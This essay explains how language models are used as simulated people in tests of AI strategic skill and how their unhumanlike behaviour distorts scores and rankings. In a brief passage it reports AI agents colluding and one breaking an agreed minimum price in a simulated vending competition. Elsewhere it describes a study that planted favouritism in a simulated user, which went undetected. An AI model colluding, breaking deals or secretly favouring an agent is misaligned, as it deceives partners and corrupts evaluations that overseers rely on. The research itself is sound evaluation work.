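# Language models as stand-ins for people in tests of strategic skill

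## What simulated people are used for in strategic tests

Some tests of AI systems measure strategic skill, meaning how well a system does when its result depends on what another party does. The system may have to haggle over a price, change someone's mind, run a shop among competitors or manage a diplomatic crisis. Using real people as the other party is slow and expensive, so developers commonly use a simulated person, which is a second language model instructed to act as a human. The scores measure how well the system does against a model, but readers want to draw conclusions about people, so the value of the scores depends largely on how closely the simulated person behaves like a real one.

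*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests AI systems on customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. In one task, a shopper called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also swap a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If the shop will do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more. The AI system at the service desk is the tested agent. Mei Davis, played by the language model GPT-4, is the counterpart (whoever fills another role in the test and deals with the tested agent). The environment consists of the order database, the software tools for changing it and the shop's written rules. The agent scores 1 if it tells Mei Davis the two correct sums of money and the database ends in exactly the state that the designers worked out in advance. Otherwise it scores 0.

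In other tests, simulated people also rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that this is common.

### How a simulated person is made

For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote a paragraph of instructions and gave it to GPT-4 as a system prompt, the text a model reads before a conversation begins. The paragraph contains private information, goals and a persona prompt, which describes the character to play (Mei Davis, for example, is in debt, sad and brief). The tested agent never sees this paragraph, because an agent that knew everything at the start could finish the task without talking to anyone.

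The agent then sends a message, and a program adds it to the chat history. The model reads its instructions and the whole history and writes the customer's next message. This repeats until the model prints a stop signal, and the program then computes the score. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines the simulated user's message at turn t as a random draw from π(· | I, S, H), where π is the model, I is the user's private information, S is a description of how the user writes, and H is the conversation so far. Because the message is drawn at random, the same customer can word the same request differently from one run to the next.

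Negotiation tests are somewhat more structured. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five simulated parties bargain over a regulation for up to fifteen turns. Each party had a private brief that listed its red lines and its objectives in order of priority. On its turn, a party saw the last five public moves and replied with one of five actions (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and a short rationale.

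Providers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, so it imitates the range of things people write. In post-training, the provider trains it further on examples of good answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and problems with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions, reasons through problems and refuses harmful requests. Andric calls a model that reproduces the spread of what people do, including late concessions and mediocre deals, a sampler, and one that finds the best move a solver. Pretraining pushes a model towards being a sampler, while post-training pushes it towards preferred and correct answers. A simulated person needs to be a sampler, yet test builders mostly use ordinary post-trained models to simulate people. Of the 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues compared,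 only four were models that developers had specialised in imitating users or human-like behaviour.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A simple bargain illustrates the game theory terms used to describe what a strategic test measures. The setting comes from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), but the numbers are invented. A buyer would pay at most $100 for a lamp, and the seller would take no less than $60. Economists call these limits reservation prices, and each side keeps its own private. If the lamp sells at price p, the buyer's payoff, or gain, is 100 − p and the seller's is p − 60. Without a sale, both payoffs are zero. Both sides prefer any price strictly between $60 and $100 to no sale, but within that range a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller. This mix of shared and opposed interests makes the bargain a mixed-motive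 game.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy, or mix of strategies, on the other side. For example, a seller might name a single price that the buyer can only accept or reject. If the buyer accepts any price up to $100, the seller's best response is to ask for $100. If the buyer rejects anything above $80, perhaps because it would feel like a rip-off, the best response is to ask for $80.

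A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Both of these pairs qualify. In the second, the buyer gets 20 by buying at $80 and 0 by refusing, and a seller who asked for more would lose the sale. So equilibrium alone does not determine which price the seller should ask. The seller also needs to know what kinds of buyers there are, and in what proportions. If a quarter of buyers would pay $100 and the rest would walk out above $80, asking $100 earns 10 on average and asking $80 earns 20. If three quarters would pay $100, asking $100 earns 30 on average, while asking $80 still earns 20.

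### Why test builders use them, and where

The obvious reason to use simulated people is that they cost less than real ones. Dou and colleagues paid crowd workers $20 an hour to hold 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, on maths tutoring and document writing. The conversations averaged more than twenty minutes each and cost around $10,000 in total. They report that simulated users cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation, and they then used simulated users to test 18 assistants.

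Simulated people also hold still. A second round of a human study never has quite the same participants, which makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, whereas a simulated customer can return with the same request as often as anyone likes. Yao and colleagues relied on this to measure consistency. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was below 25%. (The repeatability lasts only as long as the provider leaves the simulator's model alone.)

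Some tests would be hard to justify with human participants. For example, testing whether an AI system can talk people out of their savings requires letting it try, and using another model as the target avoids the risk that someone loses money.

Customer service is the most studied use, and Zhou and colleagues list software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction alongside it. In negotiation tests, models play buyers, sellers, regulators and trade associations. In persuasion tests, they play the person the tested agent is trying to persuade. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives these simulated clients detailed profiles. In Moore's *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), simulated targets report their beliefs throughout the conversation, so researchers can see where an argument worked. In crisis wargames, models play officials and rival governments.

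Simulated businesses are a slightly different case. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and must negotiate with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) covers a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and emailed each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Nothing in the article suggests that the three were meant to pass as human shopkeepers, and they don't need to resemble people if the test is used to study how AI systems treat one another. The resemblance matters once someone uses the final balance to predict how the agent would do among human suppliers and competitors.

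### The early claim that models can replace human subjects

The idea that a language model can stand in for a person came to strategic testing from social science. Most citations go to four papers from 2023. In Andric's summary, Argyle and colleagues found that a model could reproduce the response distributions of demographic groups, a property they named algorithmic fidelity. Horton found that models responded to the framing of economic choices much as experimental subjects do. Aher and colleagues replicated classic human-subject results, and Park and colleagues built a society of "generative agents" whose social behaviour looked believable. The models in these studies are now several generations old.

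*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers and market-research firms took up language models as stand-ins for people because of their low cost, their scale and their promise of data where human data are scarce. According to the paper, some of the models' early success at behaving like human subjects in the classic economic games may have come from repeating published results, since the models tested could recite the games' instructions almost perfectly.

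Even taken at face value, those findings have a second limitation for strategic tests, because much of the early evidence came from models answering fixed questions one at a time. In a negotiation, a simulated person has to respond, turn after turn, to an agent that is trying to get something from it. A model that gives the average survey answer of middle-aged voters may still give in to pressure far sooner than any of them would.

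### Four things "valid" can mean

Calling a simulated person valid can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Calling a simulated person realistic may mean that each reply seems human. The usual check is a Turing test in which a judge sees a real and a simulated conversation and has to pick the real one. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding assistants, four annotators made 312 such choices and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time. The margin of error includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Moore sets a harder standard by measuring whether beliefs change during a conversation the way people's do. On that measure, plain language-model targets scored 64, a human reference scored 80, and a target with an explicit statistical model of its own beliefs scored 81.

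Each of a simulated person's replies can seem human even when the replies together vary less than those of real people. A test may therefore require the distribution of choices to match that of people. Gao and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. People typically chose 17. Of eight models that played 1,000 sessions each in early 2024, the more advanced ones mostly chose 19 or 20, and the models' distributions differed clearly from that of the 108 human players.

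Others check whether the tested agent scores as well with simulated people as it does with real ones. An overall average can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers understated an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A study in *Ψ-Bench* had a more favourable result: the same persuading model received comparable scores with human clients and with simulated clients built from those people's profiles. However, a judge model scored both sets of conversations as similarly persuasive, which doesn't directly show that the clients were equally persuaded.

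Finally, a developer choosing between agents may only need the ranking to be right. If simulated people add ten points to every agent's score, the ranking is still correct even though every score is wrong. Dou and colleagues come closest to testing whether simulated users preserve the ranking. They compared assistants' ratings from simulated users with those from real users. When the simulators had detailed user profiles, the correlation was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, each of their 27 data points combines an assistant with a difficulty level or document type, so some of that agreement may come from harder problems lowering the ratings from both simulated and real users.

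A simulated user can become more realistic while giving a less accurate estimate of an agent's success rate. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) used 483 conversations between real people and an agent running on GPT 5.2, in a later version of the τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded in 61% of them. They then replaced the people with GPT 5.4 Mini, first without an added persona and then with personas from PPol, a method that automatically searches for persona prompts that make a simulator look more like real users. They measured realism by how far a judge model's choices were from a coin flip, where 0 meant it could not tell human from machine and 0.5 meant it always could. The PPol persona cut that distance from 0.44 to 0.09, but the error in the agent's success rate grew from 9 percentage points to 22.

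The same reversal appeared with both of the other simulator models they tried. Their explanation is that a persona can make the wording more human while also making the customer harder or easier to serve. The failures are consistent with this. With the PPol persona, the share of failed conversations in which the customer was to blame differed from the human figure by 32 percentage points, compared with 8 without the persona.

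Realism and accuracy of scores can improve together. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method improved on the bare simulator in both respects when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer. They did not test whether any of these simulators would rank several agents correctly.

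## How the counterpart's behaviour enters the score

A seller who asks $100 for the lamp earns more when more buyers are willing to pay that much, even though the seller is no more skilled. The score in any test with a counterpart depends partly on the tested agent and partly on whom it met, and a short formula separates the two.

### The score as an average over counterparts

Let a stand for the tested agent and t for a type of counterpart. A type covers everything about the counterpart that affects the result, such as what it wants, what it will accept and how it reacts to pressure. The agent's average payoff against type t is u(a, t), which may be in dollars or points, or may be 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one. A population q gives the share of each type, q(t), and the shares add up to 1. The agent's expected score against that population is

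V(a; q) = Σₜ q(t) · u(a, t)

where Σₜ means "add up over all types". In the lamp example there are two types: buyers who would pay $100 and buyers who walk out above $80. A seller who asks $100 gains 40 from the former and nothing from the latter. If a quarter of buyers would pay $100, the expected score is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 0 = 10.

A test with simulated people estimates V(a; simulated), but its readers want V(a; human), the score with the target population. The error is the difference between them:

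V(a; simulated) − V(a; human) = Σₜ [q_sim(t) − q_hum(t)] · u(a, t)

Here q_sim(t) is the share of type t among the simulated people and q_hum(t) is its share among the real ones. A simulated person who behaves like no human belongs to a type with a human share of zero. A positive error is inflation and a negative one is deflation. If three quarters of simulated buyers would pay $100 but only a quarter of real ones would, the test inflates the score of a seller who asks $100 by 20. It scores a seller who asks $80 correctly, because both types would pay $80.

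So the error depends on the agent as well as on the simulator. The differences in square brackets are the same for both sellers and add up to zero, so the error is zero for an agent that earns the same from every type, however unrealistic the simulated people are. The more an agent's payoff varies with the type it meets, the larger the error can be. Its maximum is the share of counterparts who would have to change type to turn one population into the other, multiplied by the gap between the agent's best and worst payoffs. In the example, half the buyers would have to change and the gap is 40, so the error of 20 is the maximum.

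This helps explain why changing the simulator affects scores a lot in some tests and hardly at all in others. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent that works with software tools can ask a simulated user for help. When different language models played the user, the scores of an agent running on GPT-5.5 had a standard deviation of only 2.2 on one completion measure and 1.4 on another. One would expect this if the user mainly supplies facts that any cooperative model would supply. In *GAUGE* (2026), by contrast, the average reward was 0.32 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and 0.21 when GPT-5.4 did, with the same agents, tasks and automatic checks. At least one of those averages must be wrong as an estimate for any given group of real users. *Lost in Simulation* found a gap of up to nine percentage points from the same kind of swap. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement,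 though, since several models can differ from people in the same way.

### Inflation in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses the payoffs from Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player earns more points by defecting whatever the other does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

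Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the counterpart either always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 10 × 5 = 50 against the first counterpart. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that plays tit-for-tat earns 10 × 3 = 30 against either counterpart, because neither ever defects against it.

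| Tested agent | Counterpart always cooperates | Counterpart plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 50 | 14 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |

If every simulated person always cooperates and every real person plays tit-for-tat, the test inflates the defector's score by 36 points but gives the tit-for-tat agent the correct score. This reverses the ranking, so a developer who picked the higher-scoring agent would pick the one that does worse with people.

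Less extreme populations can do the same. If a share p of counterparts always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, the defector earns 14 + 36p on average. That exceeds 30 once p is above 4/9, or about 44%. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of simulated people always cooperate but only 20% of real people do. The defector then scores 42.8 in the test and 21.2 with people, so it ranks above the tit-for-tat agent in the test and below it in reality. (A simulated person who accepts low offers too readily would have a similar effect in a bargaining test.)

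Game theory can't supply the missing human behaviour. When both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start, so the standard prediction is that both always defect. But *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) notes that experiments have consistently found that people cooperate fairly often, even in one-shot and fixed-length games. Using a counterpart that always defects would also teach a test builder little about these two agents, since the defector would earn 10 against it and the tit-for-tat agent 9.

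### Deflation in rock-paper-scissors

Simulated people can also make an agent look less skilled than it is. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the simulated person picks each move at random with equal probability, every move the agent can make wins, ties and loses equally often. Every agent therefore averages 0, so a highly skilled agent scores the same as one that always plays rock.

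Suppose, for illustration, that real people play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An agent that always plays paper wins 40% of rounds against them and loses 30%, for an average of 0.1 points a round. An agent that always plays scissors averages −0.1. Both average 0 against the random simulator, so it deflates the first agent's score by 0.1 a round, inflates the second's by the same amount, and shows a tie between agents that perform differently against people.

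Some of the best evidence on how opponents affect scores comes from rock-paper-scissors programs. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 43 programs from two competitions of the early 2000s against each other in games of a thousand rounds. The strongest, Greenberg, won an average of 288 points per game by predicting its opponents' next moves. But none of the 43 averaged more than about 1.2 points per game against the program that picks moves at random, so a contest against that program alone would have hidden nearly all of Greenberg's skill.

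### How the mix of opponents changes the ranking

The same formula gives the error in comparing two agents, a and b, as Σₜ [q_sim(t) − q_hum(t)] · [u(a, t) − u(b, t)]. This error is zero if a's lead over b is the same against every type, but it can be nonzero if the lead varies in size or sign between types.

Researchers who rank game-playing programs met this problem before anyone used language models as test subjects. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, estimate a player's strength from wins and losses. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that an agent's Elo rating rises if the organisers enter many copies of an opponent it beats. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a rock player gets a high rating if enough scissors players join the tournament.

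The choice of opponent can change the ranking in less artificial games too. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed results for three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which judges positions, and one with a policy network, which proposes moves. Zen won 60% of its games against the value version, and the policy version won 30%. A test with the value version as the only opponent would therefore rank Zen above the policy version, even though the policy version beat Zen every time.

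A test about people has a target population, so the weights on opponents have to come from data on people. If 40% of real opponents behave in some way, that behaviour should get 40% of the weight. Balduzzi and colleagues instead propose to choose the weights by computing a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each side picks an agent from the results table. Adding copies of an agent then doesn't change the ranking, which is useful when nobody can say which opponents should count.

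So far, every agent has met the same mix of simulated people. But a language model might treat some agents better than others, for instance because it prefers text like its own. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a bias by telling a simulated user to excuse a selected agent's errors, accept its flawed work and give it warmer feedback. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks. Agreement with a ranking based on real users' reactions fell by 0.04 on a scale where 1 means an identical order, a small but statistically reliable drop. Three existing sets of checks on simulator quality, including adaptations of those from Dou and colleagues and *SWE-Together*, failed to detect the favouritism.

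### Why matching the average is not enough

Comparing the average behaviour of a simulated population with that of people can miss a serious error, even in a one-off deal. Suppose half of real lamp buyers would pay up to $70 and half up to $100, while every simulated buyer would pay up to $85. The average limit is $85 in both populations. With the seller's minimum still at $60, asking $85 earns $25 from every simulated buyer but an average of only $12.50 from people, because half of them refuse. Asking $100 earns nothing from simulated buyers but an average of $20 from people. A test with the simulated buyers would therefore rank a seller who asks $85 above one who asks $100, although the second earns more from people.

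Current models partly fit this profile. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models' predictions with human data from economic games and personality surveys. Across nine tasks, Claude Opus 5 came fairly close to the human average, missing it by about a quarter of a human standard deviation. However, its answers varied less than people's, with a standard deviation only 53% as large. For the other leading general-purpose models they analysed, the figure was between 54% and 70%.

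Repeated play raises another difficulty, because the counterpart's behaviour then depends on earlier moves. Singh and colleagues define a strategy as a function from the history of both players' moves to a probability of cooperating next. Two strategies can have the same average rate of cooperation but lead to high scores for very different agents.

Suppose an agent that always defects and an agent that always cooperates each play the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a real person who uses tit-for-tat. The person cooperates in 10% of rounds with the defector and in all rounds with the cooperator, an average of 55%. A simulated person who ignores history and cooperates at random in 55% of rounds matches that average. But the defector earns 14 and the cooperator 30 against the real person, while against the simulated one they earn 32 and 16.5, so cooperation is no longer the better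 strategy.

Differences between counterparts' strategies can be hidden in the data while both players cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or each other. They note that always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger (cooperate until the other player defects, then always defect) look identical until somebody defects. After that, they differ a great deal. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent that defects only in round five of ten earns 32 against an unconditional cooperator, 29 against tit-for-tat and 17 against grim trigger. An agent that never defects earns 30 against all three.

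In the experiment, GPT-5.2 retaliated for longer than people did. Without chat, it punished a defection for 2.4 rounds on average, and in around six cases out of ten it kept punishing until the game ended. Human players punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds. The comparison is imperfect because the participants knew they were playing an AI, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, which gave them few occasions to punish. Still, if a simulated person punished for as long as GPT-5.2 did, an agent that occasionally defects would score too low, even if the simulated person cooperated in most rounds.

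People may also follow different rules with different partners. When players could chat before every round, participants cooperated in about 85% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and about 8 percentage points less with another person. Their estimated strategies differed more than their cooperation rates. Tit-for-tat accounted for 40% of play against humans and none against the AI, where unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy at 40%. Anwar and Georgalos caution that these estimates are uncertain, because the two strategies differ only after a defection, and fewer than one in six rounds against the chatting AI followed one.

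In human data that Gao and Raffo (2026) took from an earlier experiment for *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing. This makes sense, since retaliation and goodwill have less value with someone you won't meet again. Of five small open models, none showed a comparable drop, and two cooperated more with changing partners. Each model played only one trial of 100 rounds per condition, and results from models of about seven or eight billion parameters provide little evidence about current leading ones. But the comparison is a good check, because a simulator tuned to match the 56.1% would still be badly wrong with changing partners if it didn't respond to the change.

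The counterpart's rule also includes whether they learn and when they quit. The agent that always plays paper scores 0.1 a round only while people keep to their habits, and someone who notices the pattern will switch to scissors and win every round. If a person quits a ten-round prisoner's dilemma after the first betrayal, and unplayed rounds score zero, the agent that always defects scores 5 instead of 14 or 50. A simulated person who never learns or quits would miss both effects.

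A simulated user also has to leave a conversation for the reasons a real user would. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues cut some simulated conversations short, so that users had fewer chances to inspect the agent's work and ask for corrections. Their ordinary simulated users took more turns than real ones, so the shortened conversations scored higher on matching human session lengths and the human mix of actions. To better capture how users respond to the agent's behaviour, they also measured how much more likely a user is to react negatively after an agent's error than after a turn without one. A simulated user who complains at random could match people's overall rate of complaints but would fail this comparison.

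### Why more runs do not help

Any test result also contains random error, because the agent happens to meet some counterparts and not others. If the payoffs have standard deviation s, the average over n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n, so a hundred times as many runs would cut the standard error to a tenth.

Running more games brings the average closer to V(a; simulated) but doesn't reduce the gap between that and V(a; human). In the earlier illustration, the agent that always defects scored 42.8 with simulated people and 21.2 with real ones. Its payoffs in the test have a standard deviation of 14.4, so the standard error is about 1.4 after 100 games and about 0.14 after 10,000, but the score is inflated by 21.6 in both cases. The longer test only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. A hundred games with randomly chosen members of the target population would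 estimate the right value with a standard error of 1.4, so even a small human sample can be more useful than a very large simulated one. Such a sample can also be used to correct the simulated scores statistically. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators and concluded that doing well with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

### Score against a population and exploitability

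Exploitability is another measure of strategic skill, and it does not depend on what typical people do. It is the amount an agent loses to an opponent who plays a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors, so its exploitability is one point a round, the highest possible. An agent that picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

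The score against a population estimates how well the agent will do with the people it is likely to meet. Exploitability measures how badly it could do against someone who has worked out its strategy and wants to beat it. A shop choosing an agent to haggle with ordinary customers needs the population score most. If customers can swap tricks online, the shop needs to know the agent's exploitability as well, because more customers may learn how to beat it.

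Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither measure is enough alone, and the results from their 43 programs show why. The table gives points per thousand-round game. Its last column shows the most that any of the 43 programs won from the program in that row.

| Program | Average score against the population | Largest loss to one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
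| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Phasenbott earned more than Biopic from the population but was about three times as exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues subtract exploitability from earnings, which puts Biopic ahead. This weights the two measures equally, a choice the user of the test has to make. Nobody can exploit random play, but it earns nothing from other players' mistakes. To profit from people who favour rock, an agent has to favour paper, which a clever opponent can exploit.

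In a mixed-motive game, the opponent's gain is not always the agent's loss, so an agent may still score well against a best-responding opponent. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which leaves the tit-for-tat agent with 27 points. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 against its best responder, who defects throughout, and one that always defects scores 10. A worst-case test must therefore specify whether the opponent maximises its own score or minimises the agent's.

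Simulated opponents are easier to justify for measuring exploitability than for predicting scores with people, because an opponent can expose a real weakness without playing like a person, provided it searches well. Checking every possible strategy usually takes too much computation, so researchers report the worst loss they have found, and the true worst loss may be larger. When the 43 programs played one another, their losses in their worst matchups averaged 316 points per game. The average rose to 420 when Lanctot and colleagues trained learning algorithms specifically to beat each program.

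## Evidence that simulated people are too cooperative, and its limits

In the prisoner's dilemma example, the agent that always defects got an inflated score because most simulated people kept cooperating whatever it did. Language models might behave like that, since providers train them to be helpful. But "too cooperative" can mean two things, and a model can be one without being the other. In a bargain, it means offering more or settling for less than a person would. In a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it means cooperating more often than people do.

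### A trading game played by people and by models

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of people and language models in bargaining. In its game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take nine turns in all. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the program picks one of them at random to make the trade. Everyone can see the trades and who holds which chips, but not what the chips are worth to the others. A player's surplus is the amount by which trading raises the value of their chips.

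Suppose a red chip is worth $0.90 to Ann and $0.20 to Ben, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to each of them. If Ann gives Ben five green chips for five red ones, she gains $2.00 and he gains $1.50. If she gives him eight green chips for the five red ones, she gains only $0.50 and he gains $3.00. The total is $3.50 either way. Ann's generosity changes how the surplus is divided but not its size, so a test that measures only the group's total surplus can't detect it.

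Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States to play in groups of three, and paid them $4 plus their surplus in cash. Each group played two games, making 144 in total, with two, three or four colours. The researchers then replayed every game from the same starting position with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, entirely of Gemini 1.5 Pro, or entirely of a Bayesian program written for this game. The program tracks what chips might be worth to the other players, updates those estimates after each decision, and makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself.

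The table gives the results for three colours. The best possible surplus is the most the group could gain if all values were public and nobody ended up worse off.

| Players | Share of best possible surplus | Proposer's average gain from an accepted offer | Chips given per chip requested, accepted offers | Chips given per chip requested, refused offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
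| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o and people created about the same total surplus, and the three-point difference between them is well within the margin of error. But people tended to swap chips one for one, while GPT-4o's accepted offers gave away 1.77 chips for each chip requested and earned the proposer about a third as much. Gemini 1.5 Pro also made generous offers, but its groups captured much less of the available surplus.

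Qian and colleagues describe the models' style as concessionary and report that the models' offers met few refusals, while the Bayesian program's met many. People's offers were accepted more often than the program's. The paper doesn't give overall acceptance rates for any group. The nearest figures come from a later experiment with the same kind of game. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gave 243 people access to an AI assistant, and between 44% and 51% of turns ended in a trade, depending on the type of assistant. An offer fails only if both of the other players decline it, so if the two decided independently and were equally willing, each would have accepted only 25% to 30% of offers.

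### Generosity or bad arithmetic

The models may have made generous offers because they were bad at the game. They were instructed to make as much money as possible and to propose only trades that would gain them something, but many of their proposals would have lost them money. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 30 cents on average each time another player accepted its offer. A model could have shared the gains without making a loss.

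The prompts may also have contributed. A model that received an offer was told how much its wealth would change if it accepted, while a model making an offer had to work out its own gain. A model that misjudged the value of its chips would make some accidentally generous offers, and the receiving model would readily accept them because its prompt stated the gain. This would produce concessionary offers and few refusals even if the models had no tendency to be agreeable. Qian and colleagues suggest other explanations, including training on cooperative dialogue and a tendency to avoid risk, but their experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

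Two smaller models in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, behaved differently. About 90% of their offers swapped exactly one chip for one other. They rarely proposed a losing trade, but they also rarely proposed one that would earn them much. An agent tested against such timid traders would face a different problem than one tested against a partner who gives chips away.

More elaborate prompting can also change the result. Zhu and colleagues built an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and groups made up only of these agents reached 59.5% of the best possible surplus in simulation, compared with 53.7% for people. But Qian and colleagues found that having the larger models draft several offers and choose the best made no significant difference to the surplus.

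### What groups of one kind leave unknown

Qian and colleagues never put a person and a model in the same group, so the models' high acceptance rate could come from generous offers, from receivers that readily accept low offers, or from both. Only the second would inflate the score of a tested agent that makes low offers.

A simple bargain shows how large that inflation could be. An agent divides 100 units by making one offer, which the counterpart can accept or refuse. If the counterpart refuses, both get nothing. Agent A offers 10 and agent B offers 40. The acceptance rates below are invented.

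| Tested agent | Score if the simulator accepts everything | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| A, which offers 10 | 90 | 0.30 × 90 = 27 |
| B, which offers 40 | 60 | 0.95 × 60 = 57 |

The simulator inflates A's score by 63 units and B's by only 3, which is enough to reverse the ranking. The ranking can reverse even if only some of the simulated people accept every offer. If a share s do so and the rest behave like real people, A scores 27 + 63s and B scores 57 + 3s, so A ranks higher when s is above one half.

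Now suppose that a simulator refuses every offer below 40. It gives B a score of 60 and A a score of 0, which deflates A's score by 27. If copies of this simulator bargain with each other and always offer 50, every offer is accepted. The same would be true of copies of the simulator that accepts everything, if they also offered 50. Acceptance rates between copies therefore wouldn't distinguish the two simulators, even though they distort the stingy agent's score in opposite directions.

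The gap between refused and accepted offers suggests that GPT-4o did not accept offers indiscriminately. The offers its copies refused gave 0.92 chips for each chip requested, about half as many as the offers they accepted. But players value chips differently, so this ratio doesn't show how good a refused offer was for the receiver. A better test would give models and people the same offers, including very low ones, and record how often each group accepts.

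Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing a mixed group of people and machines. In one version of their experiment, players could delegate a turn to an AI agent, and the other players couldn't tell whether a person or the AI had acted. Zhu and colleagues report that players without assistance earned 21.6% more surplus when others delegated. This fits the idea that machine partners inflate a player's score, but players chose when to delegate, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The agent's prompts were also designed to make it trade better than people rather than imitate them.

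Whether people believe they are bargaining with an AI also matters. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than those with the human label. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

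In mixed experiments, if people know which player is the model, the model's results will reflect both how it bargains and how people treat AI systems. A test with simulated people could also inflate an agent's score if the agent will have to disclose that it is an AI but its simulated counterparts treat it as they would a person, because the test will miss any penalty that real people impose.

### Earlier comparisons in dilemmas and disputes

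Older studies of economic games also support the belief that models are unusually cooperative. *A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people. When the chatbots differed from typical human behaviour, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. Those models are now several generations old.

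Even GPT-4 could be harsh in repeated games. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play the prisoner's dilemma against a partner who defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. A model can therefore be generous at the start of a game and unforgiving later, and a test that used such a model to simulate people would score an agent too low if it made one mistake and then tried to repair the relationship.

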